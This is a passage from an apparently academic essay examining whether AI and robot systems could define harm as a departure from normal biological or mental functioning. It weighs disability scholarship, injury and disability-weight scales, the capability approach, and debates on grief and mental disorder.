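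The limits therefore don't apply to the care robots and household robots for which a general definition of harm would matter most. What researchers know about the people such robots would meet is uneven:

- **Children.** Car safety research has gone furthest here. NHTSA's *Development of Improved Injury Criteria*, from the American road safety regulator, describes plans to extend a crash standard from the average-sized man to small women and children, using additional dummies. For infants, researchers have also relied on skull specimens, hospital records of falls and computer models. Pain experiments like those in Mainz would be hard to justify with children.
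- **Older people.** Age made little difference to pain in Mainz, but nobody there was over 66. Pain thresholds also say little about how easily a bone breaks.
- **People with fragile bones.** Going by bone density alone, the 75-year-old woman in the osteoporosis example has about six times an average young adult's risk of fracture. A push that only begins to hurt a metal worker may still be safe for her, but the Mainz data can't establish that.
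- **People with little sensation.** Someone with nerve damage in the feet may not feel a robot pressing on them, and so may not pull away. If a designer measured this person's own pain threshold, the limit would come out dangerously high.

The last case shows why avoiding pain can't replace avoiding injury as the goal. It also shows a strength of the biological proposal, which counts a crushed foot as a harm whether or not the person feels it. DGUV itself warns that the Mainz results can't readily be applied to people who are ill.

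A designer could respond by setting every limit for the most fragile person likely to be present. This would be safer, but the robot might be too slow or too weak to help anyone out of bed. Catalogues of harms that link hazards to particular people's vulnerabilities are a more flexible solution, provided someone has the data to fill them.

### Comparing one injury with another

A robot sometimes can't avoid every risk. If it is carrying a tray of hot drinks and someone stumbles into its path, it may have to choose between a likely bruise and a possible burn. To choose, it needs estimates of how severe each injury would be as well as how likely.

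The Abbreviated Injury Scale is only partly suited to measuring how far an injury departs from normal functioning. Its numbers are ranks, so an injury at level 4 isn't necessarily twice as bad as one at level 2. *The definition of major trauma using different revisions* notes that the scale is also weighted towards the risk of death. An injury that is unlikely to kill but leaves lasting disability can therefore rank lower than its effect on the person's life would suggest. The paper also notes that the same injury can get a different severity in different editions of the scale.

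A companion scale, the Injury Impairment Scale, is meant to fill this gap by scoring the impairment an injury is likely to leave a year later. *The burden of road traffic accidents in a French Departement* describes how 35 experts agreed on its scores, which take account of mobility, thinking, the senses, pain, sexual impairment and appearance. A facial scar may matter a great deal to the person who has it even if every organ works normally, and how much it matters depends on other people's reactions. The scale therefore covers more of what victims care about, but it again relies on more than biological function to do so.

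### Asking the public who is healthier

The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much ill health different conditions cause around the world. To measure injuries and diseases on the same scale, it gives each condition a *disability weight* between 0 (full health) and 1 (equivalent to death). Multiplying the weight by the number of people with the condition gives the *years lived with disability* in a year. *Hearing Loss Prevalence, Years Lived With Disability, and Hearing Aid Use* reports a weight of 0.267 for severe hearing loss with ringing in the ears, so 1,000 people with it count as losing 267 years of healthy life each year. Near vision loss has a weight of 0.011, so 1,000 people with it count as losing 11 years.

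The weights come from surveys of the public in nine countries. *The contribution of general medical conditions to the non-fatal burden* describes the method. Respondents read short descriptions of two imaginary people's symptoms and what each can and can't do, then decide who is healthier. The more respondents agree, the farther apart the two conditions are on the scale. The four European countries alone supplied 30,660 respondents.

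These comparisons show how far apart the conditions are relative to each other, but not where any of them lies between full health and death. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* reports that the question meant to establish this in the European survey didn't work. The researchers instead fitted their results to earlier weights, using 172 conditions that both studies had covered. The finished scale ran from 0.004 for mild anaemia to 0.677 for severe multiple sclerosis.

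### The weight of hearing loss

The weight for complete hearing loss rose several-fold between the 2010 and 2013 editions of the study, after researchers reworded the description of the condition, though the condition itself had not changed. Some of the rise may be due to new respondents, but its size suggests that the weights depend heavily on what the description mentions.

This can change a decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that editing one sentence raises the weight for losing one's hearing from 0.04 to 0.2, while the weight for another injury stays at 0.1. A system that minimised total weight would go from treating hearing loss as less than half as bad as the other injury to treating it as twice as bad. It would then put protecting people's hearing ahead of preventing the other injury.

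The study answers the charge that such weights pass judgement on people's lives by saying that they measure loss of *health*, not loss of welfare. This fits the survey question, which asks who is healthier, not whose life is going better. A respondent can consistently say that a deaf person is less healthy but lives just as well, and many deaf people would insist on at least the second claim.

The answer is harder to reconcile with the rewording. A defender could say that the new description measured the loss of health more accurately because it included effects on daily life that hearing respondents had failed to imagine. That may well be true, but how much trouble deafness causes in a conversation depends on whether the other person can sign, so a description that includes that trouble also measures something about the people around a deaf person. If the description leaves such effects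 out, the weight depends on what hearing people imagine deafness to be like. Neither version cleanly separates the loss of a bodily function from its consequences in a particular society.

A much larger survey, of 468,541 respondents, raises a different doubt. When researchers in China derived weights from it, complete hearing loss came out as *less* serious than severe or profound loss, although the descriptions clearly got worse from each level to the next, as Hampton, Haigh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Letter to the editor*. Tuberculosis also came out as less serious in people who had HIV. There may be some explanation for this, but it is hard to see how losing the rest of one's hearing could improve one's health. So even when the question is only about health, the answers don't always reflect how well the body works.

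Even if the authors' answer were entirely right, an AI system choosing between two injuries would still need to know which would be worse for the person, and the authors say the weights don't measure that. A violinist might reasonably prefer a broken leg to a small loss of hearing, even if the public considers someone with the hearing loss healthier.

The weights are still useful where the differences are large. Severe hearing loss with ringing weighs about 24 times as much as near vision loss, so a several-fold error wouldn't reverse their order. When two weights differ only by a factor of two or three, a change of wording could reverse their order, and a system that has time to ask the person should ask.

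## What do disability scholars object to?

Disability scholars have drawn different conclusions from cases like deafness, which causes less trouble among people who can sign. Some deny that biology divides people into normal and abnormal. Others accept that many disabled people's bodies work less well in some respect, but deny that this makes their lives worse. A developer could answer some of these objections by adjusting the biological proposal, but would have to give it up to answer others.

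The sociologist Saad Nagi separated a condition of the body from its consequences. Boorse (2010), in *Disability and Medical Theory*, explains Nagi's scheme, which one can illustrate with an office worker who gets a back wound that severs his spinal cord:

- The wound is the *active pathology*.
- The blocked nerve signals below it are the *impairment*.
- His inability to walk or run is the *functional limitation*.
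- His inability to reach his job in a building without wheelchair access, or to go on playing tennis with his wife, is the *disability*.

A man who can't walk because of a wound could return to work if his workplace had a ramp, without any change to his body. Under the biological proposal, the wound harmed him by stopping his legs from working, but whoever left out the ramp did not harm him.

Writers on disability use these words in different ways. Here, "impairment" means any atypical or limited capacity of body or mind, such as being unable to walk, as distinct from the disadvantages that society attaches to it.

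### Amundson on normal function

The philosopher Ron Amundson rejects the idea of biological normality altogether. In *Against Normal Function* (2000), he compares it to race, which people once thought was a deep biological division. He argues that calling some bodily variations abnormal expresses a prejudice against unfamiliar ways of functioning.

As part of his case, Amundson distinguishes how well someone does something from the way they do it. How well people get around depends on how far, how fast and how easily they can travel. Walking and wheeling are two ways to get around. On a smooth pavement, a wheelchair user may cover a mile faster than most people on foot, so an unusual way of moving can work very well. Amundson also discusses a goat that walked on two legs.

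Boorse replies that Amundson seems committed to denying that seeing is a normal function of human eyes, or that normal goats walk on four legs. This would discredit much of biology and medicine. The reply is convincing against the comparison with race, but it does not refute Amundson's distinction, because someone can hold both that eyes are for seeing and that a blind person reads well by touch.

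Amundson's suspicion has some historical support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability*, there may have been no general concept of disability or impairment until nineteenth-century scientists began to sort human variations into categories of abnormality. But a late concept can still refer to something real, as the concept of oxygen did when chemists developed it in the eighteenth century.

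### Is deafness a dysfunction?

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes raises a subtler problem in *Disability, Health, and Normal Function*. She accepts that most physical disabilities involve some pathology, but doubts that theories of normal function can explain why. Her main example is deafness:

1. On Boorse's theory, a part is dysfunctional only if it contributes less than is typical to survival or reproduction.
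2. In a modern industrial society, deafness doesn't by itself shorten people's lives or make them less fertile. Barnes cites a large British study in which deaf people often had worse blood pressure and more diabetes, but no detectable difference in life expectancy.
3. So it is unclear in what sense deafness reduces the *ability* to survive and reproduce.

Barnes argues that judging each body part by its function, instead of judging the whole person, would make too many people abnormal. On this approach, a deaf person's ears are abnormal because ears are for hearing and theirs don't do that job. But many people lack the palmaris longus, a tendon in the wrist, and a missing tendon can't do its job either, yet doctors regard its absence as ordinary variation. The ear must differ from the tendon because hearing matters more for survival or reproduction, which brings back the original question.

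A naturalist could say that hearing does matter more, because it warns people of traffic and fire, and that deaf people compensate with flashing alarms and a careful look before crossing. This seems right, but it relies on how deaf people would manage in a world without flashing alarms, and somebody has to choose that world for the comparison. The selected-effects account avoids the choice by appealing to what natural selection kept ears for. Cohen reports, in an introduction to Barnes's chapter, that Barnes considers both repairs and still finds problems.

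This argument matters less to a developer than to Boorse. Nearly everyone, including Barnes, agrees that deafness is a departure from typical hearing. The dispute that affects users is over whether an AI system should treat that departure as something to correct.

### The usual way as the goal

*Rights of People with Disabilities* (Silvers, 2001) begins with a 1966 argument by Jacobus tenBroek, a law professor who was blind, that hardly anything matters more to people's social and economic lives than a legal right to be out in public. Such a right requires streets, buses and shops that people can use as they are, whether or not they can see or walk.

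In an earlier essay, *A Fatal Attraction to Normalizing* (1998), she objected to treating the usual way of doing things as the goal. One of her examples is children born with short or missing limbs after their mothers took thalidomide. Doctors fitted many of them with artificial limbs that made them look more normal but often worked less well than the children's own methods. According to Cohen, the legal scholar Ani Satz similarly argues that health care in general favours walking over wheeling, often without regard to which works better, and calls this a form of eugenics. One can accept her point about effectiveness without calling the preference eugenics.

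Suppose that in ten minutes a woman can cover 300 metres on crutches, with some pain, or 1,000 metres in a wheelchair. A rehabilitation system that scores how close her walking is to normal will recommend the crutches, while one that scores how well she gets around will recommend the wheelchair.

A defender of the biological proposal could use Amundson's distinction to define normal functioning as normal *mobility*, whatever the means. That would give the right answer here. But how far the woman can travel in a wheelchair depends on kerbs, lifts and the quality of the wheelchair, so the system would no longer be measuring only her body.

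### The social model

In 1976 a British group, the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation, distinguished impairment from disability. It defined impairment as lacking a limb or having a defective limb, organ or mechanism of the body, and disability as the disadvantage that society causes when it takes little or no account of people with impairments. This view became known as the *social model*.

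Amundson had argued that surroundings matter because human beings build most of their own environment. Stairs suit people who can climb them because such people designed the buildings. The advantage of having species-typical abilities may therefore come partly from earlier decisions about whom to build for, and not only from a natural fit between a species and its environment.

The World Health Organization's classification of functioning includes cases in which other people cause almost all of the disadvantage. Boorse describes two. In one, a person with vitiligo, which leaves pale patches on the skin, lives in a community that mistakes it for leprosy. In the other, a man works with AIDS patients, and his neighbours shun him because they suspect he has caught the virus. He may have no impairment at all. The biological proposal can't count the shunning as a harm unless it eventually makes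 him ill.

People can also be badly suited to a place without having any dysfunction. People who move to high mountains at age 2 grow up with about a third more aerobic capacity than those who move at 16. An adult from the Peruvian coast who takes a labouring job in the Andes may therefore never match the locals' aerobic capacity, although his lungs adapted normally to the coast. Boorse himself doubts that the lack of a dysfunction should matter morally if such a person has a good reason to live there.

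The social model goes too far if it blames society for every disadvantage of disability, since a ramp doesn't relieve nerve pain. Barnes (2020), in *Replies to Commentaries*, credits the model with great political success but thinks it is false, and says it has alienated some people whose disabilities are painful or get steadily worse. But a developer doesn't have to accept the whole model to see a gap in the biological proposal. If society causes part of the disadvantage, a standard based only on bodies and minds will miss that part.

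Boorse thinks he can accept even the radical version, as long as it is a claim about ethics. Its supporters could say that normal human abilities exist, but justice requires people to redesign the world until it no longer matters who has them. His theory allows this, because calling something a disease doesn't settle how to divide effort between treating individuals and changing their surroundings. He also denies that normality has any value in itself.

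This defence works well for Boorse but poorly for the biological proposal. The objections from Silvers and the social model are mostly about what to aim at, which Boorse's theory doesn't address. The biological proposal does address it, because it needs the premise that functioning below normal is bad for people.

### Disability as a mere difference

Barnes rejects that premise for physical disability. On her *mere-difference view*, being disabled makes a person different from most people but doesn't by itself make them worse off. She accepts that disability has drawbacks, including limitations with biological causes, some of which would remain in a just society. But she holds that disabled people's lives can be just as good as other people's.

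Barnes compares disability with being female. Human reproduction burdens women's bodies more than men's, and paid maternity leave doesn't remove the exhaustion or the pain. This doesn't mean that women are worse off than men overall, or that the remedy for their disadvantages at work is to alter their bodies. Barnes admits the comparison is incomplete, because the difficulties of disability usually last longer and often affect more of a person's life.

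She doesn't extend the view to health. Pollution and poverty do much of their damage by making people ill, and she thinks it would be a disaster to say that poor health is just as good as vibrant health. So she and a defender of the biological proposal could agree that a factory harms its neighbours by damaging their lungs.

But Barnes also accepts that many disabilities consist partly of health problems. Multiple sclerosis damages nerves, and some people with it use a wheelchair. On her view, a system might treat the nerve damage as bad for a user's health without assuming that using a wheelchair makes the user's life worse. When she wrote these replies, Barnes had not yet explained how health and disability are related, so a developer can't tell from her view where to separate the two.

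### What disabled people report

How well disabled people's lives go is partly an empirical question. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3 per cent said their quality of life was good or excellent, though most outside observers regard such lives as undesirable.

Many doctors share the observers' opinion. For *Physicians' Perceptions of People with Disability and Their Health Care* (2021), Lisa Iezzoni and colleagues surveyed 714 practising US physicians, and 82 per cent said that people with significant disability have a worse quality of life than nondisabled people.

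These results conflict less than they seem to. If three quarters of nondisabled people rated their lives as good, compared with 54 per cent of seriously disabled people, the doctors would be right about the average but still wrong about many patients. Also, the interviews were meant to explain why some disabled people report good lives, not to estimate how many do.

Studies with a comparison group are more informative. Gill (1999), in *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'*, summarises several for the campaign group Not Dead Yet. In one, 86 per cent of people with high-level quadriplegia rated their quality of life as average or better, but only 17 per cent of the emergency staff who treat such injuries thought they would do so if they were injured in the same way. Another study found no difference in life satisfaction, frustration or mood between 190 physically disabled people and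 195 nondisabled people.

Not Dead Yet opposes assisted suicide, so it had a reason to choose favourable studies, and the studies are now old. But the gap between 86 and 17 per cent is large, and it suggests that people who haven't lived with an impairment predict its effects badly, even when they work with patients who have it. A language model that learned about quadriplegia mainly from what nondisabled people write would probably learn their inaccurate predictions.

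### Does adaptation explain the reports away?

A sceptic could say that disabled people have simply got used to a worse life. Tom Shakespeare, a sociologist who studies disability, distinguishes several things that getting used to it could mean. The Dish's *Disabled But Not Despairing* (2014) quotes his explanation:

- *Adaptation* is finding another way to do something, such as wheeling to a place instead of walking there.
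- *Coping* is gradually expecting less. Someone who once wanted a ten-mile ramble becomes content with half a mile.
- *Accommodation* is learning to value other things.

Adaptation gives no reason to doubt disabled people's reports about their lives, since a person who goes to the pub in a wheelchair really does get there. Accommodation gives little reason either. People who take up painting when they can no longer climb may enjoy it just as much, and nobody concludes that new parents are deceived about their lives because their values have changed. Coping is the sceptic's best case, because the person has lost something and stopped minding, but nearly everyone copes this way as they get older. A sceptic who discounts only disabled people's reports would have to assume that disabled people's lives are worse, which is the point in dispute.

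Adaptation to an impairment matters more for judging the event that caused it than for judging life with it. If an attacker blinds a man, the attack harmed him even if he is as happy five years later as he was before. So when people with an impairment report that their lives are good, this doesn't show that causing the impairment is harmless.

### Would it be acceptable to cause a disability?

Critics use cases like this against the mere-difference view. They argue that if being blind is no worse than being sighted, blinding someone should be no worse than any other change that leaves people equally well off. Since blinding people is plainly wrong, they conclude that being blind must be worse.

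Barnes argues in *Valuing Disability, Causing Disability* (2014) that causing disability can be wrong even if being disabled is no worse than being nondisabled. Blinding people interferes drastically with their bodies, and learning to live without sight is slow and distressing, even if their lives afterward are just as good. Similarly, it would be wrong to change people's sex without their consent, though neither sex is worse than the other.

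This argument works well for adults. Babies are a harder case because they have few habits to unlearn, so the transition is easier for them. The objection to interfering still applies, but it seems to apply equally to an operation that would let a deaf baby hear. Most people think it is fine to cure a baby's deafness but terrible to deafen a hearing baby. To defend that difference, one probably has to say that it is better to be able to hear, at least in the world as it is.

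An AI system can avoid much of this dispute by following a rule against causing impairments without consent. Supporters and critics of the mere-difference view can both accept that rule for adults. They would still disagree about how strongly a system should recommend a cure to parents or to a disabled adult who hasn't asked for one.

### The welfarist account

Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu define disability by well-being instead of normal functioning. On their *welfarist account*, set out in 2009, a disability is a stable trait that significantly reduces a person's well-being in their circumstances, not counting any reduction caused by prejudice. It doesn't matter whether the trait is typical of humans. Poor self-control could be a disability even though it is common, and deafness might not be one for someone who lives among people who sign.

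Under this account, a trait counts only if it makes life go worse, which supplies the link between trait and harm that biology doesn't provide. But it is hard to separate prejudice from the rest of a person's circumstances. Suppose that, on an invented ten-point scale, a man who can't walk has a well-being of 7 and would have 8 if he could. Employers who refuse to hire him account for 0.6 of the difference, buildings without ramps for 0.3, and pain for the remaining 0.1. If only the employers are prejudiced, their 0.6 is excluded, and his inability to walk lowers his well-being by 0.4. If leaving out ramps is prejudice too, the loss is 0.1, which may be too small to be significant. Whether his inability to walk counts then depends on a moral judgement about whether leaving out ramps is prejudice.

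A developer using the welfarist account would also have to choose a theory of well-being and estimate how happy, successful or fulfilled a user would have been without the trait. The account deals better than the biological proposal with infertility that nobody minds, but it is less neutral and much harder for a machine to apply.

### Neurodiversity and the choice of comparison group

The neurodiversity movement extends these arguments to minds. It objects to treating divergence from normal mental functioning as pathological by default, and asks for acceptance and accommodation instead. By contrast, Chapman (2021) describes the orthodox view as holding that every disability that counts as a mental disorder is a harm arising from an objective dysfunction, though society affects how the harm comes about.

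The words "by default" matter because someone can reject the default and still accept that some mental dysfunctions exist. A chatbot that dropped the default would not treat a user's autism or dyslexia as evidence of harm in itself. It would need information about a particular difficulty, such as trouble sleeping, and about whether that difficulty came from the user's mind or from something like a noisy open-plan office.

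Altinok (2024), in *Learning from disability studies to introduce the role of the individual*, tries to bring the disabled person's own perspective into naturalism. Altinok draws on *niche construction*, the process by which organisms change their surroundings, as animals do when they dig burrows, and so change what natural selection favours. People also choose and alter their surroundings, so Altinok denies that there is a single environment typical of the species in which to assess everybody. Experts usually decide which reference class a patient belongs to. Altinok wants patients to have a say, and suggests a combined judgement that uses one reference class for the patient's present and another for their future.

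This addresses a weakness in Boorse's theory, which doesn't specify who should choose the reference class. But if patients could choose freely, a blind man could compare himself with other blind people and find that his eyes were normal. Kingma used this result to show that not every reference class is suitable. If patients can't choose freely, some rule must limit their choice, and Altinok doesn't give one.

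The biology also supports less than Altinok needs. One set of criteria that Altinok cites counts a change as niche construction only if some population evolves in response, and no population will evolve because a patient moves to a flat with a lift. Altinok can point to other biologists who study how individuals choose their niches and adjust to them. But that organisms choose their surroundings doesn't show that they have authority over how others assess their health. That authority comes from respect for autonomy, which is a widely shared value, but a theory that relies on a value is no longer strictly naturalist.

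### What a normal-functioning target could make a system do

Suppose a developer ignored all these objections and told an assistant to keep its users as close to normal functioning as possible. The assistant would find something to correct in most of them. Boorse quotes American figures showing that 34 per cent of adults are obese, 25 to 35 per cent are short-sighted, and 35 per cent of people aged 45 to 54 have high blood pressure. He thinks most adults may well have at least one dysfunction that affects the body as a whole.

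An AI that aimed for normal human functioning would correct disabled users the most. Parents of a deaf child who asked about sign language might hear mainly about implants, and a wheelchair user who asked about accessible hiking trails might get advice on learning to walk again. These responses would follow from that aim, even without any hostility to disabled people.

A system that had to rank patients might also give disabled people's lives less weight. The American Medical Association's guides, which doctors use mainly for workers' compensation, assign impairments a percentage of the "whole person". Boorse reports 30 per cent for female infertility, 60 per cent for total incontinence and 85 per cent for blindness. The guides combine two impairments *A* and *B* with the formula

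*A* + (1 − *A*) × *B*

A woman who is infertile and incontinent is therefore 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72 per cent impaired. If she is also blind, the figure is 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.85, or about 96 per cent, which, as Boorse remarks, leaves her with only 4 per cent of her life. The percentages are supposed to measure how far an impairment limits everyday activities, but infertility limits hardly any, and Boorse suspects that the numbers partly reflect guesses about happiness. They may be reasonable for setting compensation, but, like disability weights, they are easily mistaken for a measure of how much a person's remaining life is worth. A hospital system that used the percentages this way would treat saving this woman as worth about a twenty-fifth as much as saving someone without impairments.

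The target would also lead a system to overlook exclusion. For example, software that rejects every job applicant who mentions a wheelchair doesn't change how the applicants' bodies function, so the system would not count the rejections as harm.

Language models have trouble recognising harm of this kind. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2025), Mahika Phutane, Ananya Seelam and Aditya Vashistha collected 200 social media comments aimed at disabled people. They asked language models, other AI classifiers and 190 participants to rate how toxic and how ableist (prejudiced against disabled people) each comment was. The AI systems rated the comments as less toxic than disabled people did, and their ratings of ableism were inconsistent. Defining harm as a departure from normal functioning would be unlikely to help, because an insulting comment rarely stops anything in the body or mind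 from working.

The autism audit by Wohn and colleagues points to a different risk. A developer might use a target of normal functioning to stop models from steering autistic users away from social events. This could remove the difference the audit measured, but it could also remove the caution that some interviewees found affirming. Neither study tested a model with such a target, so how strongly it would affect the answers is unknown.

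### Capabilities instead of normal functions

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, propose a standard for AI systems that doesn't rely on normal functioning. They build on the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which asks what people are really able to do and be. In their model, what a person achieves is

*b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*)

Here *x* stands for her resources, *s* for the society she lives in, *c* for her characteristics and *f* for how she uses what she has.

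Suppose a woman who uses a wheelchair wants to borrow books, but the library has stairs. Her wheelchair belongs to *x*, the stairs to *s* and her legs to *c*. A ramp would let her in by changing *s*, and a treatment that let her walk would do so by changing *c*. The formula doesn't favour either solution. London and Heidari say that it is always an ethical question whether to add resources, change the person or reform her surroundings. This keeps the most plausible part of the social model without denying that bodies matter.

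They then set two necessary conditions for an AI system, or anyone else, to be allowed to affect a person:

1. If she was able to live in a way that reaches a minimum level of every basic capability, she must still be able to.
2. For each of the lives that she considers best among those open to her, she must still have an option that is at least as good by her own values.

Suppose the library replaces its ramp with stairs. Under the biological proposal, this does not harm the woman, since nothing has happened to her body. The change might not violate the first condition either, because she might still reach every minimum without the library. But if using the library was part of one of the lives she valued most, and nothing as good remains, the change violates the second condition.

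The second condition is strict enough to forbid changes that a person might welcome. London and Heidari let people value several things without putting them on a single scale. Suppose a woman rates the lives open to her for career and family, and one of the best scores 8 for career and 3 for family. A change replaces that life with one that scores 7 and 9. She might be delighted, but the condition forbids the change unless another option scores at least 8 and 3. An assistant that applied this literally could do almost nothing with significant effects. London and Heidari say that they don't currently intend computers to check compliance with the conditions, and that the model should help experts in AI and ethics understand each other.

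Their account of paternalism is easier to use. In their example, a man absorbed in conversation steps onto the wrong train, and his friend pulls him off. The friend is justified because he knows where the man wants to go, the man has overlooked a fact, there is no time to tell him, and a tug on the arm is a minor intrusion. A chatbot nearly always has time to tell its user what they have overlooked, so it would rarely be justified in steering a disabled user towards a treatment or away from a party instead of explaining the considerations and letting the user decide.

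### Is the list of capabilities less contested?

London and Heidari take their basic capabilities from Nussbaum's list of ten, which includes bodily health, practical reason, control over one's environment, affiliation and play. People disagree about what makes a life good, but London and Heidari argue that everyone has an interest in being able to form, pursue and revise a plan for their own life, and that doing so requires these capabilities. That argument is easier to accept than a rule that everyone should walk or enjoy parties, and few people object to including play on the list.

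The same disagreement arises over how to set the minimum levels. London and Heidari let the minimum depend on a person's characteristics, but not on her resources or society. They do this because some people with profound disabilities could never reach the same minimum as others, for example in how much they control their environment.

But someone then has to decide which impairments lower the minimum. If a deaf man's minimum for affiliation is lower because he is deaf, his isolation among colleagues who can't sign may count as acceptable. If his minimum is the same as everyone else's, he is entitled to an interpreter or colleagues who learn some signs. Setting a separate minimum for deaf people resembles comparing them only with each other, so it raises the reference class problem again.

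The list also includes bodily health, which needs its own definition. A developer could use normal functioning to define health, where even Barnes agrees that something important is at stake, and judge the other nine entries separately. This would stop the system from treating exclusion as harmless or wheelchair use as a failure. It would not settle how much health to give up for more affiliation or play, and London and Heidari deliberately provide no common scale for comparing them.

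Their model assumes adults who are competent to make their own decisions. For people who aren't, they endorse the usual rule that someone else should choose what the person would have chosen, based on the goals and values the person has expressed. This can guide care for a man with advanced dementia, who may have left plenty of evidence of his goals and values. The rule gives little guidance for a woman with a profound cognitive disability who has never been able to express a life plan. A care system would then have to rely on signs of pain and pleasure, on the people who know her, and on how well her body works.

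## Can psychological harm be defined as mental dysfunction?

Under the biological proposal, causing psychological harm would mean making some part of the mind work worse than human minds normally do. To apply this, a developer needs a list of mental functions, like the list of organ functions in a physiology textbook. But researchers disagree about what fear and sadness are for. A monitor can show that a heart is failing in a patient who can't speak, but no instrument can show that her fear or sadness is malfunctioning.

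In the 1970s, Boorse suggested taking a list of normal mental functions from psychoanalysis, as Wren-Lewis and Alexandrova recount in *Mental Health Without Well-being* (2021). The id would supply motivation, the ego would reason, and the superego would fit a person for life with others. Neurosis was then a disease because it disrupted the functions of the ego and the id. But psychiatrists were removing psychoanalytic categories from their diagnostic manual at about that time, and Wren-Lewis and Alexandrova know of nobody who has proposed a replacement list for Boorse's theory. Wakefield instead relies on evolutionary psychology, which divides the mind into modules that natural selection shaped for particular tasks.

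### What fear, sadness and belief are for

Fear looks like the easiest case, since it keeps people away from danger. *What are Mental Disorders?* (Brinkmann, 2024) illustrates Wakefield's view with a soldier who is rightly afraid before attacking. On this view, a person has a disorder if a defective mental module makes them feel the same fear in safe everyday situations.

But natural selection would have produced a fear that sometimes comes when there is no danger. Suppose that staying put when a predator is near is 100 times as harmful as the effort of running away. Running from a rustle in the grass is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 in 100. Near that threshold, an animal that runs is running from nothing about 99 times out of 100. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse compares this to a smoke detector, which people tolerate even though burnt toast sets it off. So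 being afraid in a safe place is weak evidence of dysfunction. How many false alarms are too many depends on how much dangers harmed our ancestors, which nobody can measure well.

The function of low mood is more disputed. Varga (2011), in *Defining mental disorder*, discusses three kinds of evolutionary explanation for mental illness, and they give different verdicts on depression:

- In a *breakdown* explanation, part of the mind fails at the job it evolved to do. Depression is then a dysfunction.
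- In a *mismatch* explanation, that part works as it evolved to, but people's surroundings have changed. Low mood may have helped people in small groups to accept a loss of status and change their behaviour. People now compare themselves with far more rivals, so the same response may come too often and do no good.
- In a *persistence* explanation, the response still helps people today.

If a mismatch explanation is right, a severely depressed person may have no dysfunction on Wakefield's account, because the mechanism that produces low mood is doing what natural selection shaped it to do. Varga counts this as a serious objection. Defining functions by recent selection, as Griffiths and Matthewson do, wouldn't clearly help. If low mood has stopped being useful, the mechanism may have lost its function, and without a function it can't malfunction.

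People hold false and badly supported beliefs all the time without being ill, so failing to represent the world accurately, which is presumably what beliefs are for, isn't enough to make a delusion a mental dysfunction. Poor logic doesn't distinguish illness from health either. *Normative preconditions for the assessment of mental disorder* cites a study in which people with schizophrenia were better than average at logical reasoning. Doctors also tend to examine a person's rationality more closely once they suspect a mental illness. An ordinary patient can refuse treatment for a foolish reason or for none, as the English judge Lord Donaldson confirmed, but doctors may take the same refusal as a sign of incompetence if they already suspect that the patient is mentally ill.

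### Grief and depression

The best-known application of Wakefield's theory distinguishes depression from ordinary grief. Suppose two men have slept badly, eaten little and enjoyed nothing for six weeks. The first man's wife died six weeks ago, but nothing has happened to the second. A symptom checklist gives the same result for both. On Wakefield's view, the first man's mind is probably responding to a loss as human minds evolved to, while the second man's is producing the same response without a loss, which suggests a dysfunction. Wakefield and the sociologist Allan Horwitz argue that psychiatrists diagnose depression too often when they count symptoms without considering their causes.

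The contrast is persuasive at six weeks, but it doesn't show when grief becomes a disorder. The fourth edition of the American diagnostic manual treated up to two months of depressive symptoms after a death as normal. Wakefield doesn't endorse the manual's criteria, but Varga argues that Wakefield has no objective way to set such a limit. If Wakefield takes the evolved response to be whatever most people do, he has the same problem as Boorse in choosing a cut-off. People also differ in how they respond to a loss, and natural selection often produces such variety.

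Psychiatrists have since changed when they count grief as a disorder. The fifth edition dropped the two-month exception in 2013, and a revision in 2022 added *prolonged grief disorder*, which adults can be diagnosed with once a year has passed since the death. The World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD) sets the minimum at six months. A widow who is still overwhelmed after nine months could therefore have the disorder under the ICD but not under the revised fifth edition.

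Even if we could distinguish grief from depression perfectly, we could not use that distinction to identify harm, because a person can be harmed while her mind works normally. Suppose a hospital's software confuses two patients and tells a woman that her son has died. She grieves for a day before the hospital corrects the mistake. Her mind has worked normally throughout, and it would be more worrying if she had felt nothing. The biological proposal implies that the message did her no harm, which is plainly wrong.

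This is not an objection to Wakefield's account, because he is defining disorder rather than harm. He accepts that ordinary misfortunes make people suffer without giving them a disorder, and he wants psychiatrists to stop treating such suffering as illness. But a developer who used his test of dysfunction as a test of harm would be treating the absence of a disorder as a reason to ignore the suffering.

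### How much depends on culture

In Wakefield's analysis, culture affects only whether a dysfunction is harmful, but Brinkmann argues that it also affects the dysfunction itself. Drawing on the anthropologist Tim Ingold, he points out that genes do nothing outside a developing body in a particular environment, so nobody can separate the evolved module from what upbringing added to it. Brinkmann wants a theory that treats mental disorders as both natural and cultural, and as disorders of persons rather than of mechanisms inside them.

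On its own, the argument from development would apply to hearts too. Diet and exercise affect how hearts develop, yet we can still determine that they are for pumping. Culture is a special problem for minds only if the standard of normal functioning itself varies between cultures.

There is some evidence that what counts as mental dysfunction depends on culture. *Normative preconditions* describes an exercise in which researchers turned the criteria for personality disorders back into instructions for behaviour. One was "be able to tolerate real and imagined separation". How much separation a person ought to tolerate differs between a society where adult children live with their parents and one where they leave at 18. A girl who behaves in a Western way in rural Turkey might seem to have a personality disorder, as might a girl with rural Turkish habits in the West. The equivalent instruction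 for a kidney, to filter the blood, is the same in every society.

This difference fits Fulford's view that judgements about hearts look like plain facts only because people share the values behind them. If he is right, judgements about some mental conditions should look like plain facts too. Judgements about advanced dementia do, since hardly anyone thinks it is a matter of opinion whether something has gone wrong.

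At least for grief, Fulford's explanation seems better than the naturalist reply that biologists know less about minds than about hearts and that the disputes will end once they know more. Even a complete biology would not settle the disagreement about grief. If biologists proved that grief evolved to last eight weeks, a widow whose religion asks her to mourn for a year would hardly accept that she had been ill since the ninth week.

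### Mental health without well-being

Mental health can be defined by how well a person's life goes, which avoids having to list mental functions. The World Health Organization defines it as a state of well-being in which people realise their potential, cope with normal stresses, work productively and contribute to their community, but few people manage all of this.

Boorse argued that a theory of mental health needs no such ideal, because a mind is healthy if no part of it works below the normal level. He gave three reasons. A disease can be cured, but no one is ever completely happy or fit. Ideals also conflict, since the same person can't be both the best sprinter and the best marathon runner. Finally, calling an ideal "health" presents a controversial view of how to live as if it were medicine.

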